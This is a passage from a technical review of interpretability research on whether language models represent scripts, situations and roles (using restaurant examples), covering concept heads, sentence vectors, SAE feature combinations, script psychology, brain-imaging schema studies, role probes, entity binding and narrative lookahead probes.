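Induction heads, the best-known copying heads, copy tokens. For example, if "waxwing" appeared earlier in a text as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model reaches another "w", an induction head finds the earlier "w" and makes "ax" more likely. This helps the model repeat text word for word, but a restaurant unit needs the meaning of "menu", not its spelling.

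Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words and names in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They placed a name of several tokens after a string of random tokens, and then repeated the random string and the name's first token. Next, they made a corrupted prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other tokens. They copied one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the repeated name began, and measured the effect on the name's *second* token, $c_2$:

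$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid\text{output copied})-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted})\Big)$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names. A head that only copied the next token would help with the first token of the name but not the second. When random strings replaced the names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, which suggests that the heads carry meaningful units and not just several tokens at once. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the early-middle layers. They tend to attend to the last token of a word, where the model has already combined the word's tokens.

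To find out what these concept heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Ablating the concept heads harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. Ablating the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. When asked to repeat a sentence, Llama-2-7b paraphrased it after the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads. Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a loop in computer code as a single line meant to do the same thing. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

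The concept heads also work across languages. The researchers took the outputs of 80 heads from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to answer with the Chinese translation of the Spanish word, such as the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of another group of heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

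These results are strong evidence that attention can move a meaning without its wording, but each experiment moved only one word or name at a time. To represent a meal, a model must bring several such meanings to the same position, and the researchers didn't test what a model does with them there.

### What a full stop stores

The full stop is a natural place to look for a collection of meanings because it is the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. In sentence B, the vector there could combine information about the soup, the wait and the tip.

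McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of a sentence this vector contains in seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. They trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, and counted any wrong word as a failure. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time at all five depths they tried. For lists of three to five nouns it was usually right more than 85% of the time, and for longer sentences with varied grammar more than 50%.

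The researchers then asked how the vector keeps track of which word goes where. Simply adding up word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same result. They found that they could approximate the full-stop vectors with a formula that pairs each word with a role:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The vector $f_i$ stands for a word and $r_i$ for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, so "cats" as subject and "cats" as object give different results. $W$ and $b$ are a learned matrix and offset. For the longer sentences, the approximation worked much better when the role was a word's position, counted from both ends, than when it was its grammatical role.

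The full stop therefore seems to hold something close to a word-for-word record. A model that stored only the words of sentence B in order would do well on this test without representing a meal. The reconstruction, like a probe, also doesn't show that the original model uses the information, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers approximated the vectors in every layer of GPT-OSS, at every input position that varied from one prompt to another. The model was almost as accurate with these approximations on tasks such as arithmetic, simple computer programs and turning sentences into questions. Approximations based on task-specific roles worked better than those based on position alone. The researchers also edited roles. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description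 of the subject. The model then generally responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit to words or roles, the model behaved as intended about 90% of the time.

Editing a word's own position was usually enough to change which word was present. Changing the word's role worked much less well unless other positions were edited too. The structure of a sentence is apparently spread over several positions, so a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) may miss part of it.

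Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the vectors of selected tokens to zero while models answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary: the model still did well when almost all vectors except those of full stops and question marks were zeroed, and did very badly when only those were zeroed. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but in no layer was it both sufficient and necessary.

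*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that removing articles, commas and other common function words consistently lowered scores on a general knowledge test and a long-text reading test. This is weaker evidence about storage, because the deletions also make the input unusual text. A restaurant feature might be active at the full stop in one model and at "tip" in another, so a search limited to one kind of token could miss it.

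### How an earlier feature contributes to a later one

Once cues have arrived at a position, an MLP has to combine them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, provide a way to calculate how much an earlier feature contributes. They replaced individual MLPs with transcoders, a single-layer version of the cross-layer transcoders described earlier, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a single position, feature $i$ contributes directly to a feature $j$ in a later layer by

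$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_i$ is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and $e_j$ is the direction that the later feature reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If a "menu" feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product of $d_i$ and $e_j$ is 0.4, the feature contributes 0.8, which is what each cue adds in the toy calculation.

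A cue at an earlier position $s$ can reach position $t$ through an attention head. Its contribution is then

$$a_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top}e_j\big)\cdot x_s$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $x_s$ is the vector at the earlier position, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Both formulas describe direct contributions only. If the cue first activates some intermediate feature, one has to apply them again at each step.

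Features do seem to combine in roughly logical ways, at least statistically. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared SAE features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. *Necessity* is the share of a later feature's active tokens on which an earlier feature was also active. *Sufficiency* is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later one was active. The researchers looked for later features linked to two earlier ones by a value of at least 0.999:

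| Relation | Two earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Like AND (necessity) | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| Like AND (necessity) | Sheep and similar animals; "Lamb" next to a particular suffix | Lamb |
| Like OR (sufficiency) | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and *Half-Life* | The word "Life" |
| Like OR (sufficiency) | Current status or ongoing action; current states or events | The word "currently" |

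These examples are much simpler than a restaurant meal. The two features that precede "Estonia" overlap in meaning and may both respond to the same word, whereas a meal feature would have to combine separate pieces of evidence. High necessity also doesn't show that the later feature computes a true AND, because both earlier features could often be active without it. When Balcells and colleagues ablated earlier features, they found that correlations between features only weakly predicted causal effects.

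Some features in later layers are narrower than related features in earlier ones. A feature in layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature in layer 4 responds to it only in court cases. This narrowing is a step towards recognising a trial, but each feature still responds to a single word.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested for combinations more directly. In Pythia-160M, they trained SAEs on the residual stream before layer 8, on what that layer's MLP adds, and on the residual stream afterwards. They then looked for cases in which an existing feature $s$ and an MLP feature $u$ together predict the activation $z$ of a resulting feature better than either does alone:

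$$\text{interaction}=\frac{E[z\mid s,u]-E[z\mid s]-E[z\mid u]+E[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)}$$

$E$ is an average over tokens, and the original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The numerator is zero when two influences are purely additive. Suppose two cues each occur independently at 10% of positions. For a unit that adds 0.8 per cue and subtracts nothing, the numerator is 1.6 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.16 = 0. For the toy unit, which responds only when both cues are present, it is 0.6 − 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.006 = 0.486.

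The researchers removed the MLP feature in each of the 262,735 combinations that remained after filtering. The resulting feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of them (14.5%). In a smaller experiment on 4,096 highly ranked pairs, they removed the existing feature instead, and the MLP feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 3,765 pairs. This is good evidence that what an MLP adds depends on what is already in the residual stream. In a partial check in Gemma-3-4B, 12,139 of the 30,000 top-ranked combinations showed strong effects.

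An effect of two standard deviations can be small in absolute terms, because SAE features are usually zero and so have low standard deviations. If a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 everywhere else, its standard deviation is about 0.01, and a change of only 0.02 would count as strong. Droste and colleagues also leave interpreting the features to later work, so none of these combinations is known to represent a scene.

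In most of the strong cases in Pythia, neither contributing feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the feature they produced. Tracing features through the model by looking for similar directions would therefore miss most of the combinations. A single feature's contribution may come from many neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that MLP neurons work in overlapping groups whose contributions add up to a concept, and that broader groups often cover the causal effects of narrower ones.

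### Does the result persist?

The way the residual stream works suggests that a restaurant feature will stay active once it appears at some layer. Balcells and colleagues found features that persist like this, including one for panic that continued through layers 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers. Its automatic labels changed far more than its activations did, going from "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 to "a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. A more abstract label is therefore not enough to show that the feature itself has become more abstract.

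But such features were a minority. At a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. The researchers checked whether missing features remained in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE had failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

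Separate SAEs for each layer can also make continuity hard to see, because each learns its own dictionary. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this by training a single SAE on the activations from all layers of a model. They used several models, mainly from the Pythia family, and the largest was Llama 3.2 3B. For each token $t$ and feature $j$, they calculated how the feature's total activation was distributed over the layers:

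$$P(\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The number $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the feature's activation at layer $\ell$. If a feature were active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance of its active layer would be 0 for each token but 4 for the two together. Similarly, in the real results, a feature was often active at just one layer on a given token, but the layer differed from token to token. The variance was about a hundred times larger across tokens than for a single token.

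The information may still last beyond one layer. In the main experiments, the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out because others had grown stronger, even if its direction was still present. In larger models, neighbouring layers were more similar and features were active at more layers. Lawson and colleagues also translated all layers into more similar coordinates before applying the SAE, but this made no clear difference.

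The results suggest that a meaning can persist across layers even when the feature that first represented it does not. For example, a feature in a middle layer might represent a meal, and later layers might carry that information in several other features that affect the next word. It may also be useful for the same feature to become active at different depths, since one text might mention the waiter, the menu and the bill in a single clause while another spreads them over a paragraph.

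### Building wholes from parts in a small network

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) come closest to a complete demonstration in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They trained transformers with three layers and 64-dimensional vectors to fill in missing symbols on a square board. Certain symbols formed fixed patterns, called objects, and four objects could form a larger composite object. The same symbol could belong to different objects, much as the word "order" can belong to a meal or a computer program. The networks never received the objects' names. As in BERT, each position could use the whole board.

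Inside the trained networks, the representations of different symbols from the same object became more alike, while those of identical symbols in different objects became less alike. Both effects were strongest in the attention outputs, as one would expect if attention gathers context. To test whether a network used this information, the researchers swapped the entries that best identified one object with those for another. In two detailed examples, swapping 10 to 20 of the 64 entries was enough to make the network fill in the missing symbol from the wrong object. It took about 40 when the entries were chosen at random.

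They then tested whether the composite representations were built from the object representations or directly from the symbols:

- **Are the object representations necessary?** The researchers changed the object information at one stage and left the identities of the symbols intact. At the next stage, a probe could no longer identify the composite correctly.
- **Are they sufficient?** They replaced each symbol's vector with the average vector for its object, which removed the symbol's identity and position. The network still formed the correct composite representation. When they used averages from the wrong objects, it didn't.

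Both results held in all the runs the researchers report. When they replaced one composite representation with another, the network filled in the missing part as if it belonged to the other composite. The edit worked in the second attention layer but had little effect in later layers, even though probes could still read the composite there.

The network developed clear representations of composites only when, during training, the researchers sometimes hid an entire object, which it could infer only from the other three objects. When they hid only scattered symbols, the network could fill them in from the surrounding object. If language models learn in a similar way, they would develop a feature for a meal only if it helped them predict words that the nearby text doesn't already make obvious. "Tip" after "left a" in sentence B is a plausible example.

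A restaurant meal is much less regular than a composite on a board. The network was given a small set of patterns repeatedly, while a meal may lack a waiter, a menu or a bill. In a related test, Ferry and colleagues varied some of the symbols within an object. Probes trained on one version of each object recognised the other version perfectly in the later attention layers, but each object had only two versions.

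Researchers have observed language models separating word senses at 32 billion parameters, copying word meanings at up to about 8 billion, and storing sentence content at up to 27 billion. The evidence for combinations of features comes mainly from Pythia-160M, with partial support from Gemma-3-4B. The three-layer networks are the only ones in which researchers have shown that representations of parts produce a representation of the whole, and that editing the representation of the whole changes the output. For a comparable test in a large language model, researchers could remove the features for the soup, the wait and the tip from sentence B and check whether a later feature for the meal disappears.

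## Do the features capture events and roles, or only topics?

A unit that counts restaurant cues can detect that test sentence B (the soup, the wait and the tip) is about a meal. It doesn't record that the woman was the one who ordered, or that she ordered before she waited. A "restaurant" representation inside a model could be any of three things:

- A topic: words about food and dining are likely here.
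- A script: people order, eat, pay and leave, usually in that sequence.
- A situation model: this woman asked for soup, waited twenty minutes and left a tip.

Most published evidence about individual features shows only that they respond to topics. Better evidence that models represent who did what comes from experiments using very short stories and text about boxes and beakers. These experiments also suggest that models may not represent this information with features for kinds of situations.

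### Scripts, frames and situation models

*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts to account for people's knowledge of everyday situations, and described SAM, a computer program that used them to understand stories. A script lists roles, props and a sequence of scenes. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a restaurant script adapted from Schank and Abelson's later work. The customer starts out hungry and with money, goes through the scenes of entering, ordering, eating and exiting, and ends up with less money and no longer hungry. If a story mentions only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left, a reader who knows the script can infer that he ate.

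Bower and colleagues tested whether people share such knowledge. They asked 33 students to list about 20 things that people do at a restaurant. Of the 730 actions listed, all but four were named by more than one student. In later experiments, people who had read stories based on scripts often mistook typical but unstated actions for ones they had read. They did so more often after reading several stories with similar scripts, such as visits to a doctor and a dentist.

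People also tended to recall misplaced actions in their usual order, but only when most of the story was in order. When the researchers shuffled all 12 actions, people remembered that the story was mixed up and arranged the actions almost at random.

Bower and colleagues proposed that the false memories arise because readers store a story's own statements and separately mark the matching actions in the general script. A language model could likewise represent both the usual course of a meal and one particular meal, so evidence for one representation doesn't rule out the other.

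They also describe scripts as fuzzy concepts, with many typical traits but few defining ones. For example, someone can go to a restaurant and not eat. A feature can therefore reasonably recognise which script applies by counting cues, but it needn't represent what usually happens next.

The linguist Charles Fillmore's frames emphasize roles more. *What is Frame Semantics?* uses a standard example, the commercial transaction, in which a buyer gives a seller money in exchange for goods. "Buy", "sell" and "pay" all belong to this frame but describe it from different sides. The trade feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku could detect such a frame. But "the monk sold cloth to the merchant" and "the merchant sold cloth to the monk" both describe trade, so the feature could be active on both without encoding who paid.

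A situation model goes further and represents the particular events a text describes. The linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch developed the idea in 1983. *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2024) describes three levels in their theory: the exact wording, the propositions it expresses, such as chase(dog, cat), and the situation itself.

*Perspective taking in language* describes a classic experiment that separates the last two levels. People read that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. In a later memory test, they often chose a version in which the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. The two versions express different propositions but describe the same situation, because the turtles are on the log.

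Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky proposed in 1998 that readers follow five dimensions of a situation: time, space, causes, intentions and the people involved. In their account, a reader builds a model of the current event and merges it into a running model of the whole story. For sentence B, the reader's model would include the woman's wish for soup, the twenty minutes that passed, and probably a restaurant that the text never mentions. Zwaan (2015) argues in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* that human readers also draw on simulated perception and movement, but a language model could track all five dimensions without such simulation.

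### A waiter who orders from a customer

Two unusual texts separate the three possibilities. The table shows what each kind of representation should contain:

| Representation | "The waiter ordered from the customer" | "She left a tip. Earlier, she had asked for the soup." |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Dining, exactly as if the customer had ordered | Dining, exactly as in the usual order |
| Script | Roles that conflict with the usual ones, which a reader might mistakenly swap back | Ordering before tipping, because that is how meals usually go |
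| Situation model | A waiter who wants something from a customer | Ordering before tipping, because of the word "earlier" |

The second text is a weak test because its events follow the script's usual order. A stronger test would describe a café where customers pay before they eat. A situation model would place payment before the meal, whereas a script alone would still place it after.

The first text also needs a control. A feature that responds differently to "The waiter ordered from the customer" and "The customer ordered from the waiter" may be responding only to word order, since the vector at a full stop can hold something close to a word-for-word record of the sentence. A better comparison adds "The customer took the waiter's order", in which the customer comes first but the waiter still does the ordering. This sentence should be grouped with the first one if the feature represents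 roles, and with the second if it represents word order.

The published descriptions of the trade and error-reporting features don't include tests of this kind, so either feature could still represent only a topic.

### Restaurants and airports in the brain

A brain-imaging study from 2018 offers a design that researchers could borrow. Baldassano, Hasson and Norman, in *Representation of real-world event schemas during narrative perception*, scanned 44 people as they followed 16 stories of about three minutes each. Half the stories took place in a restaurant and half at an airport, and each had four stages, which Baldassano (2018) lists in *Event Schema Stimuli*:

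| Stage | Restaurant | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entering and being taken to a table | Entering the airport |
| 2 | Sitting with menus | Going through security |
| 3 | Ordering and waiting for the food | Walking to the gate and waiting |
| 4 | The food arrives and people eat it | Boarding and sitting down |

The stories had very little else in common. According to *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory*, which used the same material, the restaurant stories included film clips from *Mr. Bean* and *Pulp Fiction*, and audio versions of scenes from *My Cousin Vinny* and *The Big Bang Theory*. If a film clip and an audio story produce similar brain activity, the similarity can't come from the pictures or the plot of either one. In simplified form, the comparison is

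$$D=\bar r_{\text{same script}}-\bar r_{\text{different script}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between the activity patterns for the same stage of two different stories. A positive $D$ means that two restaurant stories resemble each other more than a restaurant story resembles an airport story.

Baldassano and colleagues found such shared patterns across stories, people, and film and audio. A statistical model that divides a recording into hidden stages could tell restaurant stories from airport stories with high accuracy and line up the stages of different stories that shared a script. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, the shared patterns were weaker when the events were out of order. Scrambling a story leaves its topic unchanged, so this is the study's best evidence that the patterns reflect a script. It isn't conclusive, because people may also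 find a scrambled story harder to follow.

In the main comparison, a brain region that represented only the topic would also give a positive $D$, because restaurant stories contain food and airport stories contain planes. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* (2025) avoids this problem by using stories about weddings in two cultures, called North and South, whose sequences of rituals overlap. A network that included the hippocampus represented which culture a couple came from. Other regions represented the current ritual, the one before it, or the particular path that the wedding took. Knowledge of a general pattern could therefore be separated in the brain from a record of what had just happened.

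A later study from Baldassano's laboratory used 16 audio stories, according to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News. Each story paired one of four places (a restaurant, an airport, a grocery shop or a lecture hall) with one of four social scripts (a breakup, a proposal, a business deal or a romantic first meeting). Directing listeners' attention to either the place's script or the social one shifted where they perceived one event ending and another beginning. As Quanta Magazine's *How Event Scripts Structure Our Personal Memories* (2025) explains, someone who watches a proposal in a restaurant might follow either script, and the choice affects which details they remember.

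These stories would also make a good test for a language model. A feature for restaurant meals should be active in all four restaurant stories, including the breakup. A feature for proposals should be active whether the proposal happens in the restaurant or the airport. The crossed design separates the place from the social event, but not the topic of restaurants from the restaurant script. To separate those, researchers could add a scrambled version of each story, or a news report about restaurant rents.

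### Did fine-tuned models learn who did what?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most negative result on language models in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*. They tested what they call scenario cognition, the ability to connect a role, such as "director", with the person who fills it. They used 500 invented facts so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. In one example sentence, the film director Paxton presents a new movie idea to the producer Helen and the actor Blake.

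The researchers wrote ten versions of each fact with the help of other language models, and fine-tuned ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the resulting 5,000 sentences. They split each sentence after its first verb and trained each model to produce the rest from the first part, such as "Film director Paxton presented". They then gave each model 1,581 incomplete sentences about roles, such as one missing the name of the director who presented the idea to Helen and Blake.

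The table shows how often five of the models gave exactly the expected words. For the last column, the researchers added 30% of the role questions to the training data and tested the models on the other 70%:

| Model | Memorised descriptions | Role questions | Role questions after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
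| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.87 on the memorised descriptions and between 0.10 and 0.24 on the role questions. Practice with the question format raised the role scores, but no model got above 0.31.

Exact matching somewhat overstates the gap because the models often added irrelevant text, which counts as a failure even if the answer contains the right name. On a measure of how many of the expected words appear in the answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.41 before practice and 0.51 afterwards, still far below its 0.97 on the memorised descriptions.

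More importantly, these questions test stored facts rather than comprehension of text in the prompt. The prompt doesn't include the sentence about Paxton when the model has to name the director, so the model has to retrieve the fact from its weights. Language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that run from B to A, a known weakness called the "reversal curse".

Ma, Li and colleagues argue that the reversal curse can't explain their results, because the ten versions of each fact put the people in different orders. But splitting sentences at the verb may have reintroduced the problem. In "Film director Paxton presented", the name is part of the input. If the training penalised errors only in the second part of the sentence, as is common, the model would have been trained to produce "Paxton" only on versions that put the name after the verb. A person who can see the sentence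 when asked who directed the film has a much easier task.

### Why the role probes are hard to interpret

The same study also probed the models' activations as they processed the sentences, which comes closer to testing comprehension. For each pair of a role and a name, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the vector at the role, $h_e$, and the vector at the name, $h_a$, whether the two belong together. They did this for the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three. Precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines them, stayed below 0.5 for every model at all three depths. No depth was consistently better, and scores didn't rise as the models memorised more of the facts.

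This looks like strong evidence that the models don't represent roles, but a linear probe can't do the task even if they do. Its score is a sum of separate contributions from the role and the name:

$$s(e,a)=w_e\cdot h_e+w_a\cdot h_a+b$$

The two correct pairs, director–Paxton and producer–Helen, must both have positive scores, so the sum of their scores must be positive. The two wrong pairs, director–Helen and producer–Paxton, contain the same four vectors, so their scores have the same sum. But both of those scores must be negative, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

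The 0.5 baseline is also misleading. About 47% of the pairs in the data were correct, so a probe that answered "match" every time would have a precision of 0.47, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.64. A lower F1 score means that the probe missed many correct pairs, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

Ma, Li and colleagues also tried two nonlinear probes, which could in principle solve the task, but these did poorly as well. However, there were only 3,361 pairs for both training and testing, while for Llama-3.1-8B the first matrix of the simpler nonlinear probe alone has over 33 million weights. The researchers suspect overfitting because scores for some of the larger models were close to zero. With a third method, based on attention scores, they found that matching roles and names were more strongly connected on average than unrelated words, although some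 unrelated words had even stronger connections.

A simpler test would be to train a probe to read the role from the name's vector alone. But attention can copy "producer" into the vector at "Helen" from the word before, so the probe might detect only that word and not the role. To prevent this, the test sentences could describe Helen as the woman who paid for the film instead of calling her the producer.

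### Tracking people, boxes and beakers

Results are more positive in studies where the model can see the text as it answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Event Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick a missing event or the relation between two events, both in abstract patterns and in concrete stories built on them. The difference between the patterns and the stories resembles that between a script and a particular situation. The models did about equally well on both, though far from perfectly, and improved when the researchers guided them to use the abstract pattern. However, such tests measure a model's answers, not its internal representations.

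Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied the internal vectors of two transformers, BART and T5. Some of their texts described someone pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in a row of beakers. A linear probe could read a beaker's current contents from the vectors at the words that mention it. The researchers then combined vectors from two versions of a text, each of which emptied a different beaker. The models tended to continue the text as if both beakers were empty, a state that neither version had described. The vectors therefore seem to encode something much closer to a situation model than to a topic, since every version is about beakers.

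Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that a model could guess some of these states from single sentences. For example, an instruction to drain a beaker reveals that it ends up empty. They designed a stricter test in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and describes objects being moved between them, and the model must then say what one box contains. Of the models they prompted without further training, only GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on large amounts of code as well as text, could follow the changes to a meaningful degree.

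Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a mechanism for part of this ability in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Suppose a text says that a woman ordered soup and a man ordered steak. In their account, the model adds a matching pair of tags to the vectors of things that belong together:

$$h_{\text{person }k}\approx f(\text{person})+b_k,\qquad h_{\text{dish }k}\approx g(\text{dish})+c_k$$

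The vectors $f$ and $g$ represent the person and the dish, and $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the tags for pair number $k$. To answer what the woman ordered, the model retrieves the dish whose tag matches hers. In experiments with people and the countries they live in, swapping two people's tags made models connect each person with the other's country.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories used to test the model, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. The model marks the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the text and later uses these marks to retrieve what a character believes a container holds. The stories follow a fixed template, so the results don't show how well the mechanism works in long, untidy narratives.

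Tags are more practical than a separate feature for each complete situation. With 1,000 kinds of people and 1,000 dishes, a model would need a million features to represent each pairing separately. It could instead mark the first, second and third pairs with a few tags that work for any people and dishes.

If models represent roles in this way, searching for a feature that means "the woman ordered soup" is the wrong approach. A feature for the first tag would be active on a diner in one text and on a beaker in another. Its strongest examples would share neither words nor a subject, so a reader might dismiss it as noise. The paired features in Gemma 2 2B, whose meaning seemed to change from passage to passage, pose a similar problem. A model could therefore combine an easily recognised restaurant feature with tags that record who ordered what.

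### Can researchers read the next event in a story?

Scripts and situation models should both help a model anticipate what comes next. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested whether activations contain information about events that a model has not yet written. They gave four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the instruction "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model then identified 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and assigned each one to at least one of three types:

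- Internal: a change in what a character thinks, feels or wants (54.5% of events).
- Social: a change in a relationship or social structure (25.8%).
- World-state: a change in the physical surroundings or in who possesses what (58.1%).

Three people checked the labels in 30 stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of the events as main events, compared with 28.6% of passages that described only minor actions or changes. They agreed with the language model fairly well about event types, and best about world-state changes.

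The researchers used linear probes to predict the types of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event. They scored the probes by average precision, which is computed by ranking all test positions by the probe's output. A position is correct if the event type does follow it. For each correct position, they calculate the share of positions ranked that high or higher that are correct, then average these shares. If the only two correct positions rank first and third, the result is $(1/1+2/3)/2\approx0.83$. A probe that gives every position the same output scores only the proportion of all positions that are correct.

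To find out whether the activations contain more than the text itself reveals, Jung and colleagues trained similar probes on the output of a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three types:

| Basis of the prediction | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
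| The model's own activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Embedding of the story so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average embedding of its parts | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Length of the story so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| The same output everywhere | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The activations did best in every model. They came from layer 22 of 64 in OLMo, 20 of 64 in Qwen, 36 of 60 in Gemma and 21 of 40 in Mistral, which is 31% to 60% of the way through. The researchers chose the layers that gave the best results on a separate set of stories, so other layers may also contain the information.

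In all four models, the activations predicted event types better than a constant output for at least four events ahead, and in Gemma for nine. But they clearly outperformed both main text-based methods, the embedding of the whole story and the average over its parts, only for the next event. Much of the longer-range prediction may therefore rely on what anyone could infer from the story so far. For example, an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship likely, whether or not the model has planned one. The length of the story also helps predict event types, presumably because beginnings and endings tend to contain different kinds of events.

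The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but its meaning is uncertain. The model is about to write that event, so its activations may already favour the name or verb that begins the next sentence. The event types are also broad. A quarrel and a wedding both count as social, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the activations already determine who will be involved or what will happen. The advantage could come from a script or a situation model, but also from something as general as a topic.

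Jung and colleagues also tried to steer the stories. They took the direction their probe used to predict a social event and added it to OLMo's activations at layer 27 for every token of a new story. At a strength of 16 times the direction's normal variation, adding it raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At twice that strength, adding it raised the share by 26 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 33, but 7 of the 100 stories written with the added direction contained no events. A random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so a random change to the activations can't explain the increase.

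At the lower of the two strengths, adding the direction also reduced internal changes by 7 points and world-state changes by 10, so the effect was not specific to social events. The direction may have made the stories more about relationships in general, instead of inserting a particular kind of event at a particular moment.

The same method failed in a smaller trial with Gemma, even though social events were easier to predict from Gemma's activations than from those of any other model except OLMo, whose score was almost equal. Weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced the share of social events because the text degenerated, and at the two highest strengths this happened to every steered story.

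## Does the model use these representations when it predicts text?

A feature can carry information that the model never uses. Suppose a probe finds "restaurant" in the activations at "left a", near the end of test sentence B. The model might predict "tip" from the separate words "soup" and "waited", and use the restaurant information for some other prediction or not at all. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

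Ablating single-token features showed that models use some of them, though often only slightly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the research that Anthropic's article summarises, is the most extensive test of broader representations, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers developed a way to describe an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, then swapped or removed the directions for those words. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain shares information between specialised processes.

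### How the Jacobian lens works

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect at position $t'$ is approximately linear:

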